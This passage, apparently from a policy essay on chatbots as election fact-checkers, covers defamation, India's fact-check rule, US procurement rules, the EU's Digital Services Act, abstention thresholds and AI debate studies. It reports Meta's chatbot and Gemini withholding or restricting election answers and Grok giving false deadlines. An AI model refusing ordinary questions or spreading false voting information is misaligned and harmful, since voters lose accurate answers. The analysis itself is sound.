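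- A voter who stayed home because of the answer has lost something, but the chatbot said nothing about that voter.

In Germany the publishers could sue because the overviews named them and readers could recognise them. The claim about the county would probably fail there too, unless so few people counted the ballots that readers would think of each one. A court might also treat "rigged" as an opinion, which would give the plaintiffs another argument to overcome. It would not necessarily protect the operator, since the Munich judges forbade an opinion that rested on untrue facts.

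Several of the best-known errors have the same gap.

| Error | Who might sue for defamation? |
|---|---|
| Grok's false ballot deadlines, 2024 | Nobody, because the answer accused no one |
| Grok's claim that Trump won in 2020 | Probably nobody, because the reply that Claridge quotes names no wrongdoer |
| Grok's wrong date for the Boston Common footage, 2025 | Perhaps MSNBC, if readers took it to mean that the network had passed off old footage as new |
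| Grok's description of the Los Angeles update as anomalous, 2026 | Nobody, because it accused no one |

The Hamm case suggests one way to fill the gap. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the chatbot made false statements about the clinic's doctors, but a consumer association brought the case on behalf of people who might be misled. A legislature could similarly let voters' organisations seek corrections of false election information. Parties would be tempted to set up such organisations to harass operators, so the law should cover only claims that an official record settles, such as deadlines and certified totals. That would have helped with the ballot deadlines, but not with a claim of rigging while the count is in dispute. A regulator could also act without a victim, but this would give a government power over the fact-checker's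 verdicts.

### Strict liability and the risk of silence

Some critics want operators to answer for every unlawful falsehood, much as a publisher answers for its writers. The strongest version is strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove fault. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that a company would be liable if it hired people to write its summaries, and should not escape liability by using a machine. Otherwise it has a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone software. They also calculate that, with mistakes in about 10% of overviews and 5 trillion searches a year, there could be 16,000 false summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. They also acknowledge that most errors are harmless.

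Fault is also an especially poor test for AI. An operator can know that its system will defame some people every day without knowing whom, so it may never have the knowledge about a particular victim that actual malice requires. The operator can reduce the error rate, keep the records and spread the cost of mistakes across its users more easily than anyone else involved, while Marsh can't do any of these things.

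The main objection is that operators would stop discussing elections. Suppose a company earns 1 cent from each answer about a named election official, and one answer in a million leads to a $50,000 award. The expected cost is:

$50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 cents per answer

The company loses 4 cents every time it answers, so it refuses. If the average answer is worth 20 cents to the person asking, the value lost by refusing is four times the harm prevented. The company pays for all the harm its errors cause but receives only a small part of the benefit of its correct answers. It would also have reason to suppress true reports of misconduct, since an official who had really destroyed ballots could threaten to sue too.

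The current American rule has the opposite problem. If officials almost never win, the company's expected cost is close to zero even though each answer still does 5 cents of harm on average, so the company has too little reason to spend money on accuracy.

There is little evidence on how operators would respond to liability. Google told the Munich judges that it would make AI in search impossible, and they noted that Google had not substantiated this. By the time of the judgment, Google's overview still covered the publisher and warned users not to confuse it with the dubious company. Grok also kept answering questions about Campact, and its answers were correct. But these cases involved specific claims that someone had already identified. Meta's chatbot still did not answer questions about the attempt on Trump's life long after the facts were clear, which shows how readily a company will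 withhold answers when it fears getting a sensitive subject wrong. Strict liability for anything false about any official in thousands of counties could easily lead companies to do the same. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI would no longer be profitable, but losing accurate answers about voting would do serious harm.

A better rule would require an operator to stop repeating a specific false statement once the victim has reported it with evidence, whether or not anyone was at fault. Damages would be available only in cases of fault. The operator would know which claim to fix and would have little reason to avoid the whole subject. The Munich judges considered limiting the duty to check in a similar way. In the United States, strict liability for damages over statements about officials would conflict with the actual malice rule, unless the Supreme Court decided that the rule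 does not cover machine-written text.

Strict liability would do nothing about a chatbot's answer that the count was rigged, because a case would still need a plaintiff, even though the plaintiff would no longer have to prove fault. It could even encourage such answers. An operator worried about lawsuits could train its chatbot to leave out names, so that "Ellen Marsh destroyed 4,000 ballots" became "officials destroyed 4,000 ballots". Voters would be just as misinformed about the count, and Marsh could probably no longer sue.

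## Government power over what counts as true: India, the United States and the European Union

A regulator could act against the company behind a chatbot that wrongly called a vote count rigged, even where nobody can sue. The regulator could also punish the company for an accurate answer that embarrasses the ruling party. India's central government tried to give a unit it chose the power to label claims about the government false. In the United States, federal agencies set conditions on the language models they buy, and a state attorney general threatened four companies over an unflattering answer about the president. The European Union mostly regulates how companies look for and reduce risks, rather than individual verdicts.

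### India's official fact-check unit

On 6 April 2023 India's government changed its rules for online platforms. The new rule required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host any information about the "business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading".

Under the rule, a platform that ignored the unit could lose its protection under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, much as Section 230 does in the United States. It could then face lawsuits or prosecution. The unit would not have needed to order deletions, because a platform earns almost nothing from a single post and would usually find it cheaper to delete the post than to defend it.

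The rule did not mention chatbots, but it could have affected their verdicts in two ways. First, a Grok reply on X is information that X hosts, so the unit could have labelled it. Second, if platforms deleted posts that contradicted the government, a chatbot searching for evidence would have found little besides the official verdict.

The rule would probably have mattered more for election campaigns than for vote counts. An independent commission runs India's elections, so a dispute over a vote total may not be the central government's "business". But jobs, prices and welfare payments are its business, and a governing party campaigns on its record in those areas. The governing party would have entered an election with an official unit checking criticism of its record, while opposition parties had nothing comparable.

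### Kunal Kamra v. Union of India

The political satirist Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India, and associations of broadcasters and magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The government promised the judges not to name a fact-check unit yet, and kept extending that promise while they considered the case. The Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024) sets out most of this history.

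| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April 2023 | The government publishes the rule |
| 31 January 2024 | The two High Court judges disagree |
| 11 March 2024 | A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, refuses to suspend the rule while he considers the case |
| 20 March 2024 | The government names the fact-check unit of its Press Information Bureau |
| 21 March 2024 | The Supreme Court suspends the unit's new role |
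| 20 September 2024 | Chandurkar finds the rule unconstitutional |
| 26 September 2024 | The High Court strikes it down |
| 10 March 2026 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the government's appeal |

Chandurkar had seen no need to suspend the rule in March 2024, partly because no unit existed to enforce it. The government named one nine days later, with voting in the general election due to start on 19 April. Shadan Farasat, a lawyer for the challengers, told the Supreme Court that the rule would put a "singularity of truth" before the public during the election. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, answered that the process of naming the unit had begun much earlier. That may be true, but the unit would have held its power throughout the campaign if the court's order had not stopped it after about a day.

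The Supreme Court said the case raised "serious constitutional questions" about free speech, but it left those to Chandurkar and did not decide then whether the rule was valid.

### The judges' reasons and the government's defence

The first two judges disagreed on every aspect of the case. Justice Gautam Patel found the whole rule unconstitutional. Justice Neela Gokhale thought it valid and called the fear of a biased unit "unfounded", according to Bawa (2026), in *'Important Issue'*. But she upheld a much milder version, with four limits:

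- A platform would only have to add a disclaimer to the post.
- The rule would apply only where someone knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- It would cover only the grounds on which India's constitution allows limits on speech.
- Any blocking would have to follow the existing procedure for blocking orders.

The rule itself contained none of these limits, which came from assurances Mehta had given in court. Gautam Bhatia, another of the challengers' lawyers, argued that a promise to apply an unconstitutional rule fairly does not make the rule constitutional. Chandurkar agreed that no such promise could save it.

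In the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024), the judge concluded that the rule violated the rights to equality, to free expression and to carry on an occupation. He also found that it was disproportionate and went beyond what the Act allowed. He considered the phrase "fake or false or misleading" vague and too broad because it was not defined. The words "knowingly and intentionally" did not apply to claims about the government, so a platform could have lost its protection over a post it sincerely believed was true. He also expected the rule to have a chilling effect on platforms.

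Mehta defended the rule by arguing that the government's existing power to block content was no longer enough to deal with false news. He also argued that the courts, not the unit, would have the final say, because a platform sued over a post could still prove the post true. He added that no platform had challenged the rule.

Darius Khambata, who led the challengers' case, had a good explanation for the platforms' silence. He said that companies guided by commercial interest would take posts down. Mehta's argument about the courts works only if a platform is willing to pay for a trial over a stranger's post. Even then, a judgment in the platform's favour would probably come long after the election.

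The Supreme Court took up the appeal in March 2026 but refused to reinstate the rule while the appeal was pending. Chief Justice Surya Kant nonetheless sounded sympathetic to regulation, saying that fake news could damage institutions and that clear guidelines were needed. When the challengers asked who decides what is fake, the government replied, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire's *Apex court urges balance*. A platform cannot predict a verdict from that reply, and Chandurkar had made the same complaint about the rule's wording. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal since.

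The Press Information Bureau's unit still publishes fact-checks. A Delhi High Court (2026) order mentions a "public clarification" that the unit issued on 10 June 2026 about claims concerning a minister's visit. A government can legitimately answer claims about itself, and the High Court removed only the legal threat to platforms that leave such claims up.

### Takedowns without a verdict

Arvind Datar, a lawyer for the challengers, told the Supreme Court that newer rules had made the fact-check unit redundant, and he had a point. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) describes Sahyog, an online portal that the government formalised in October 2025 and that many agencies and state governments use to send takedown notices. In February 2026 the government cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to 3. Agencies can send a takedown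 notice calling a post unlawful without establishing that it is false, so nobody publishes a verdict that a critic could check.

*'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reports that Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. The total does not show how many were political or true. Human Rights Watch reports that X has blocked scores of posts in India since February 2026, many of them satire or posts by opposition politicians. Singh also describes two notices that police inspectors in two districts sent to the journalist Sachin Gupta. Gupta says senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about the notices.

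Other people had challenged the portal in two high courts. Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court halted those cases in August 2026 while it considers whether to decide the issue itself. In the meantime, platforms have little reason to resist a notice that gives them three hours to comply.

A draft rule from the spring of 2026 would go further by requiring platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice to keep their legal protection. The ministry can write these without going through Parliament. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, warns that an advisory like the ministry's 2024 one on AI models would be binding if issued after the change. The draft would also let a committee of officials review posts about current affairs and recommend remedies, from an apology to removal. Critics call this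 a "resurrection" of the fact-check unit, according to JURIST's *Amnesty flags growing censorship risks in India’s proposed digital media framework*. The government calls the changes clarifications. In August an official said the ministry might enact the part on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

It is unclear how far any of this applies to chatbots. In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that whether they qualify for Section 79's protection depends on "the nature of the service provided", as quoted in the ANI news agency's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). If a chatbot qualifies, the government can threaten to withdraw the protection, and if it doesn't, the operator may be liable for anything unlawful the chatbot writes. An operator that doesn't know which applies has good reason to avoid displeasing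 the ministry.

### The US order on "woke" AI

The US government has put its requirements into contracts. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two conditions. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The guidance that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued in December 2025 contains the same wording.

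Trump defended the order by saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself argues more carefully that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One example it gives is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races (Federal Register, 2025). Any customer may set standards for what it buys, and a government helpline that gave partisan answers would serve the public badly.

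For a contested election, the first condition is a good one, because a model that followed it would call an unfinished count undecided.

The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to write both conditions into new contracts. At a minimum, vendors must supply their usage policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of political bias tests. Outsiders would have needed these records to judge whether Meta AI's silence about the Trump shooting was partisan, but under the guidance only the agency is sure to see them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget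 office extends it. Agencies are already applying it, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its purchasing staff in May.

Government officials would decide whether a model has broken the conditions, and the guidance provides no independent referee for questions of truth. Suppose an agency's chatbot tells a user that Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Truth-seeking requires this answer, because certification settled the matter. But Trump has long claimed that he won, and the officials who would judge a complaint about the answer work for him. A vendor could go to court if it lost the contract, but a vendor that values the contract might prefer its chatbot to give a vaguer answer and avoid the dispute.

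AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reports that critics said the order would encourage companies to censor their chatbots, and compared it to China's state-driven approach. The comparison to China goes too far, because an American company can decline to sell to the government and still offer its chatbot to everyone else. The worry about self-censorship is more reasonable. If a company sells the same model to agencies and the public, a change made to please the government could affect every user.

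An operator can change its AI for a government agency without changing it for the public, because it can give each customer a different system prompt, as xAI did for businesses using Grok. The guidance lists customisable instructions among the features agencies may ask about. Whether the order changes what voters read will depend on whether companies change the model's training, which affects everyone, or only one customer's instructions.

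The neutrality condition also has a large exception, which lets developers build in partisan judgments if users can readily see them. xAI's instruction that Grok treat news reports as biased might therefore satisfy the order if xAI published it prominently. Such disclosure helps people who read system prompts, but few voters read them.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to complain about their chatbots. He said the chatbots had put Trump last when asked to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

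Bailey accused the companies of spreading "fake news", according to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies*. The chatbots had pointed to Trump's use of the word "shylock" and to the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. He thought the chatbots should have considered the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states that Trump's first administration helped broker.

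Bailey relied on consumer protection law. In a statement from the Missouri Attorney General's office, he said the companies earn millions of dollars from Missourians, so their conduct falls within his power to prevent "fraud and false advertising". He described the inquiry as part of his work to defend free speech and expose bias in AI. A sensible argument supports his use of consumer protection law. A company that advertises a neutral assistant and secretly instructs it to favour one party has deceived its customers, and an attorney general may be the only person with the power to demand its records.

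But Bailey's evidence did little to support that argument. He said the rankings contradicted "objective historical facts", yet weighing a diplomatic agreement against an offensive remark is a matter of judgment. The users had also asked for a ranking, which meant putting someone last. An answer that Bailey disliked is weak evidence of a hidden instruction. He could have looked for one by asking the same question about other topics and comparing how the chatbots treated presidents of both parties.

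Platformer compared the letters with an inquiry by Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, who had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. Platformer called Bailey's complaint "logically opposite", since it amounted to saying that the companies did not censor their chatbots enough on the subject of Trump. A company could comply with both inquiries by handing over documents, but it would struggle to resolve both men's concerns.

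The same law could help in an election if officials used it on claims that have a clear answer. A company that promises reliable voting information and keeps giving the wrong ballot deadline after a warning may well be misleading its customers, and a judge can check the deadline. But an attorney general, who might also be on the ballot, could use the law against a company whose chatbot said that a disputed count was fair. The company would then face legal costs even if the chatbot was right.

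### Europe's duty to look for risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. European regulators named elections as one of the four main areas of risk in their first annual report, in November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

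For X, this would mean working out before an election how many people ask Grok about the vote, how often it gives a wrong deadline or names a winner too early, how fast X can correct a false reply, and whether the people who saw the reply find out it was false. X would have to record its findings, act on them and show its work to the Commission, the EU's executive, but the Act would not dictate which candidate Grok names as the winner.

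These duties cover chatbots that are part of a large platform or search engine, including Grok's replies on X and Google's AI summaries. It is less clear how the Act applies to a standalone chatbot, although one that searches the web might count as a search engine. As early as May 2024, the Commission demanded documents from Microsoft about the risks that hallucinations and deepfakes in Bing's AI features might pose to elections.

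On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The trigger was the use of Grok to produce nude images of women and children, not elections, as Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The case could still matter for elections, because it tests whether a company has to examine the risks of a chatbot before releasing it to millions of people. Digital Policy Alert's tracker page, *European Commission investigation into X's compliance with obligations under Digital Services Act*, lists the investigation as under deliberation.

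The Commission has shown that it will impose penalties. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission could find these violations without deciding whether any post was true. Giving researchers access could even make a fact-checker harder to capture, because outsiders could notice a sudden change in its answers.

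### Where regulating procedure becomes deciding truth

A regulator that controls only procedure has less power to help its political allies. An order to test a chatbot, keep records and correct errors applies in the same way whichever party the errors favour, unlike an order to call a particular claim false. A company can also follow a procedural rule while disagreeing with the government about the facts.

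The distinction weakens when the regulator has to decide whether the procedure worked. Suppose it requires an error rate below 2% and tests a chatbot on 500 election claims. An official record settles 400 of them, and the chatbot gets 4 wrong. The other 100 are in dispute, so the regulator supplies its own answers, and the chatbot's answers differ on 30. The chatbot's error rate is 1% on the settled claims, but it fails the test with 6.8% overall if the regulator counts those 30 as errors.

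| How the chatbot answers the disputed claims | Counted as errors | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the regulator on 30 | 34 of 500 | 6.8% | Fail |
| Agrees with the regulator on all 100 | 4 of 500 | 0.8% | Pass |

The regulator has not ordered the company to change any of the chatbot's answers, but the company can pass the test only by adopting most of the regulator's views. Leaving the disputed claims out of the test would solve this problem, and the error rate would be 1%, but the test would then provide no evidence about the claims that cause the most trouble in a contested election.

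The Commission has not set an error rate of this kind. Its 2024 election guidelines advise operators of generative AI to rely on sources such as official information from electoral authorities. This is good advice for questions about ballot deadlines, but in a dispute over whether those authorities counted votes honestly, it favours the authorities' side, even though they will usually be right.

Large fines also create some of the same incentives as India's rule. A company that can't predict what the Commission will consider adequate may block a whole subject to be safe. The Commission is a political body whose members are nominees of national governments. It decides when to open an investigation, and announcing one shortly before a vote could pressure a platform without any finding against it.

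Companies may also have to answer to governments that want different things. Under Vought's guidance, a US agency can ask a vendor to disclose any changes it made to comply with another government's rules. A company that made its chatbot more cautious about elections because of the Digital Services Act might have to explain the change to a US administration looking for signs of bias.

### State fact-checkers and national AI models

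Some governments run their own fact-checking projects. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, describes a Russian project called War on Fakes, which endorses claims that suit the government and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the established International Fact-Checking Network. A chatbot that trusts any site with "fact-check" in its title could give a state's claims the same weight as an independent organisation's.

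State-aligned fact-checkers can also draw a false conclusion from a correct finding. People linked to Iran's government pointed out that images of protests had been modified with AI, and presented this as evidence that the protests were staged. An official fact-checker could do the same after an election. If a voter used AI to sharpen a genuine photograph of someone stuffing a ballot box, the label "AI-altered" would be accurate, but many people would take it to mean that the ballot stuffing never happened.

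A government that controls a language model can shape its answers without labelling anything. The commentary cites tests by journalists in which Russian models often refused to answer sensitive political questions, while Chinese ones were more likely to repeat the official account. Models from each country also limited discussion of the other's politics. The evidence is partial, and a refusal could result from an official's demand, the company's caution or training on censored text, though the effect on a voter is much the same in each case.

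These concerns also apply to democracies. Many democratic governments reasonably want national AI models so that they depend less on American and Chinese companies, but the commentary warns that national models could give incompatible accounts of the same facts. Russia's government has been drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which would leave Russians with fewer ways to notice such differences.

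The commentary's remedy is for AI systems to present several perspectives on an event instead of ruling on what is true. This would make a model less useful to a censor, and it suits arguments about whether an election was fair, but it would be harmful for claims that a record can settle. Presenting "Pratt received no votes" and "Pratt received 21,870 votes" as two perspectives would have misled people about the Los Angeles count. According to the commentary, competing accounts are not all equally valid, but a system would still need a way to tell which claims can be settled.

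Private companies also have this power. Valérie Bélair-Gagnon, a journalism scholar writing on the blog Balkinization, argues that the authority to verify information has moved from public bodies to private companies. xAI's owner changed Grok's political answers more directly than any government discussed here has been shown to. But concentrating this authority in a few companies can also make it easier for a government to influence what counts as true, because it has fewer people to persuade.

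### Has a government changed an answer about an election?

What governments have actually done is less than what critics fear, though it is not trivial.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Documented control | Indian notices and orders that led platforms to restrict posts; US contract terms for language models; the EU's fine against X |
| Documented pressure | Missouri's letters about the ranking of presidents; an Indian minister's accusation that a Gemini answer broke the law |
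| Feared control | Deletions on the word of India's fact-check unit; a US agency ending a contract over an answer about 2020; a company silencing a chatbot to avoid a European fine |

No public evidence shows that any of these measures changed a chatbot's verdict on a claim about an election. The closest case involved Google's chatbot, Gemini. In early 2024, a journalist asked it whether the policies of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, were "fascist", and its answer caused outrage. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, called the answer "malicious", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's new AI advisory* (2024). He said it violated India's platform rules and several provisions of criminal law. Gemini had reportedly given no clear answer to similar questions about Trump and Xi Jinping, so Chandrasekhar had some reason to complain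 of unequal treatment.

Google said it had "worked quickly to address this issue", as quoted in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. In March, with the election approaching, the ministry issued its AI advisory, which told companies to warn users that a model's answers might be wrong. The same month, Google announced in *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* that it had begun to restrict which election questions Gemini would answer, "out of an abundance of caution".

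The order of events does not prove that the minister's threat made Google restrict Gemini's answers. Google had announced similar restrictions for the US election in December 2023, before the dispute over Modi. The original question also asked for a judgment about a politician's ideology and had nothing to do with how or when to vote. The threat may still have made Google act faster or restrict more questions than it had planned. Only Google's internal records or its correspondence with the ministry could show whether it did.

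The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that governments have not interfered. According to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), India's ministry advised platforms on 2 December 2026 to show users the takedown notices that affect them, including the alleged violation, but the advice does not cover separate blocking orders. The advice should help people whose posts are removed, but it would not help voters if an official persuaded a company to change its chatbot's answers, because no post would be removed and nobody would receive a notice.

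## Oversight when nobody can yet check the verdict

To check whether a government or company has skewed a chatbot's verdicts, an outsider would normally compare them with the right answers. In a disputed election, those answers may take weeks to arrive, and for some claims they never do. There are other ways to hold the system to a standard, though each fails for some claims. An operator can make the system decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or record its confidence in each verdict and score that later. AI systems can argue both sides of a claim in front of a person. Reviewers can also borrow the procedures that election officials use to settle close races.

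### When to decline to answer

A system should give a verdict only when

chance of error < cost of abstaining ÷ cost of a wrong verdict

Each penalty measures how much worse an outcome is than a correct answer. If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for a wrong verdict, the highest acceptable chance of error is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. With a 5% chance of error, the average penalty for answering is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the system should answer. With a 20% chance of error, the average penalty is 2, so the system should send the voter to the election office instead.

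Statisticians call this Chow's rule, and *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives a general form of it for language models. On a true-or-false claim, the more likely verdict is wrong at most half the time, so a fact-checker following the rule abstains only if a wrong verdict is more than twice as harmful as silence. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proves a related result for systems that learn from examples.

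Most tests of language models reward guessing instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A correct answer would then earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose 9. This gives the same penalties of 1 and 10, because abstaining leaves the model 1 point behind a correct answer and a mistake leaves it 10 points behind.

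The rule works only if the system can estimate its own chance of error, and current models are poor at signalling it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time. The paper also tested the models on questions that left out what they referred to, much like "@grok is this true?" under a post with three claims in it. Only 5.7% of attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

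More capable models are not reliably better at declining questions they should not answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions. Half the questions had a false premise or lacked necessary information, so the models should have declined them.

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% |
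| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no extra reasoning | 61.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, most reasoning | 76.6% | 62.5% |

Reasoning for longer helped Luna solve more questions, but it also made the model more likely to answer when it should have declined. While votes are still being counted, a voter might be better off with a model that solves fewer questions but declines more often when it should.

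### Who decides what silence costs

The rule needs a weight for each of two harms, and evidence about ballots can't supply those weights. Lei and colleagues had language models judge how harmful a mistake on each question would be, then compared some of the ratings with human ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that real-world harm might be the ideal basis for a penalty but considers this impractical, and accepts thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Such thresholds may be fine for a benchmark, but in an election the choice of weights can decide the verdict.

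Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance that officials threw away ballots. Two people accept that estimate but worry about different mistakes. The weights given to these mistakes here are invented.

| | Fears undermining an honest count | Fears missing a dishonest one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of abstaining | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a false confirmation | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of a false debunking | 5 | 20 |
| Average cost of answering "false" | 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 |
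| Average cost of answering "true" | 0.90 × 20 = 18 | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Best verdict | False | Undecided |

An election director who has received threats might accept the first set of drawbacks, while a losing candidate might accept the second, and neither would be making a factual error. The operator has to choose for everyone and should publish its choice so that people can argue about it.

AI companies have begun to see more harm in not answering election questions. In 2024, Anthropic said in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* that it would "proactively guide users away" from its chatbot on such questions. By April 2026, it argued in *An update on our election safeguards* that accurate, impartial answers from AI could help democracy. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, describes Gemini and ChatGPT also becoming more open to election questions.

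Better access to current information probably explains part of this change, but politics may explain some of it too. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they test it for bias. He writes that a refusal is not obviously a sign of bias, unless one views it through the American right's current argument about censorship. A company that adopts this measure penalizes its chatbot for abstaining, so the chatbot will answer more often on weaker evidence.

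Withholding a verdict also affects what voters believe. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in false headlines rose by 9 percentage points when ChatGPT was unsure about them, and willingness to share them rose by about 10. The size of the effect is uncertain because ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, and the version tested, ChatGPT 3.5, is now outdated. Readers had some reason to react this way, since ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 true headlines. Anyone who took "unsure" as a hint that a headline was true would have been right 13 times out of 15.

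A bare "I can't verify this" may help a rumour, so an AI fact-checker that abstains should also report whatever officials have confirmed and link to their results. States United found that leading AI platforms sent voters to their state's election site less than half the time.

### Scoring verdicts after certification

A chatbot's operator could record a probability with every verdict and wait. Once officials certify the result, anyone can compute the Brier score, a measure that comes from weather forecasting:

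Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim turned out to be true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability that the claim is true | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Giving a false claim a 90% chance of being true earns more than twice the penalty of giving it 60%. A system gets the lowest average penalty by reporting its actual estimate. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time. Reporting 70% each time gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound more authoritative gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is no better than reporting 50% for every claim.

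On the morning after the Los Angeles primary, Spencer Pratt led Nithya Raman by about 40,000 votes. A chatbot that gave him a 90% chance of reaching the runoff would get a Brier score of 0.81 if he missed it, and one that said 60% would get 0.36. Lower scores are better, but this one result would not prove the first chatbot worse, because events with a 10% chance do happen. Among 200 verdicts at 90%, however, about 180 should be right. If only 150 are, the average score is 0.21 instead of 0.09, and the system is clearly overconfident.

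Those 200 verdicts must not all depend on the same event. If they concern one county, a single batch of late mail ballots could make most of them right or wrong together, so a fair score needs verdicts from several elections. The operator must also be unable to drop its worst verdicts afterwards. It could publish a cryptographic hash of each night's log, which would expose any later change without revealing what people had asked.

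A score based on the certified result comes too late for anyone who believed the verdict, but it can help voters and regulators decide which systems to trust next time. It also depends on accepting certification as the right answer, which many people disputing an election will not do.

Some claims never resolve at all:

- **Secret votes.** If 300 ineligible people voted in a race decided by 200 votes, officials may identify the people but usually cannot find out whom they voted for.
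- **Alternative histories.** Nobody can rerun the election to see whether a candidate would have won without a chatbot's false deadline.
- **Hidden motives.** A county's records can show that a count was slow, but perhaps not whether someone slowed it on purpose.
- **Universal denials.** One case can disprove "there was no fraud anywhere", but no investigation can fully prove it.
- **Judgments.** People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the election was fair.

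Scoring these claims against the certified result would be a mistake. Certification establishes only who won, so a system that called every complaint about fairness false would look accurate just by siding with officials. But leaving the claims out lets an operator keep a good score while its chatbot makes bold statements about motives and fairness that nobody can mark wrong.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

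Reviewers who do not know the answer can have two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts, and then judge which system made the better case. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do. The researchers hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans and others online as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The 121 claims they used had been checked by experts against scientific papers. Each judge gave an initial verdict and a confidence level, questioned the AI over three rounds, then gave a final verdict. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers with access to reference sources. In the comparison sessions,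 a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people. It covered little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who got three turns of up to 100 words each.

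| Study | Format | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
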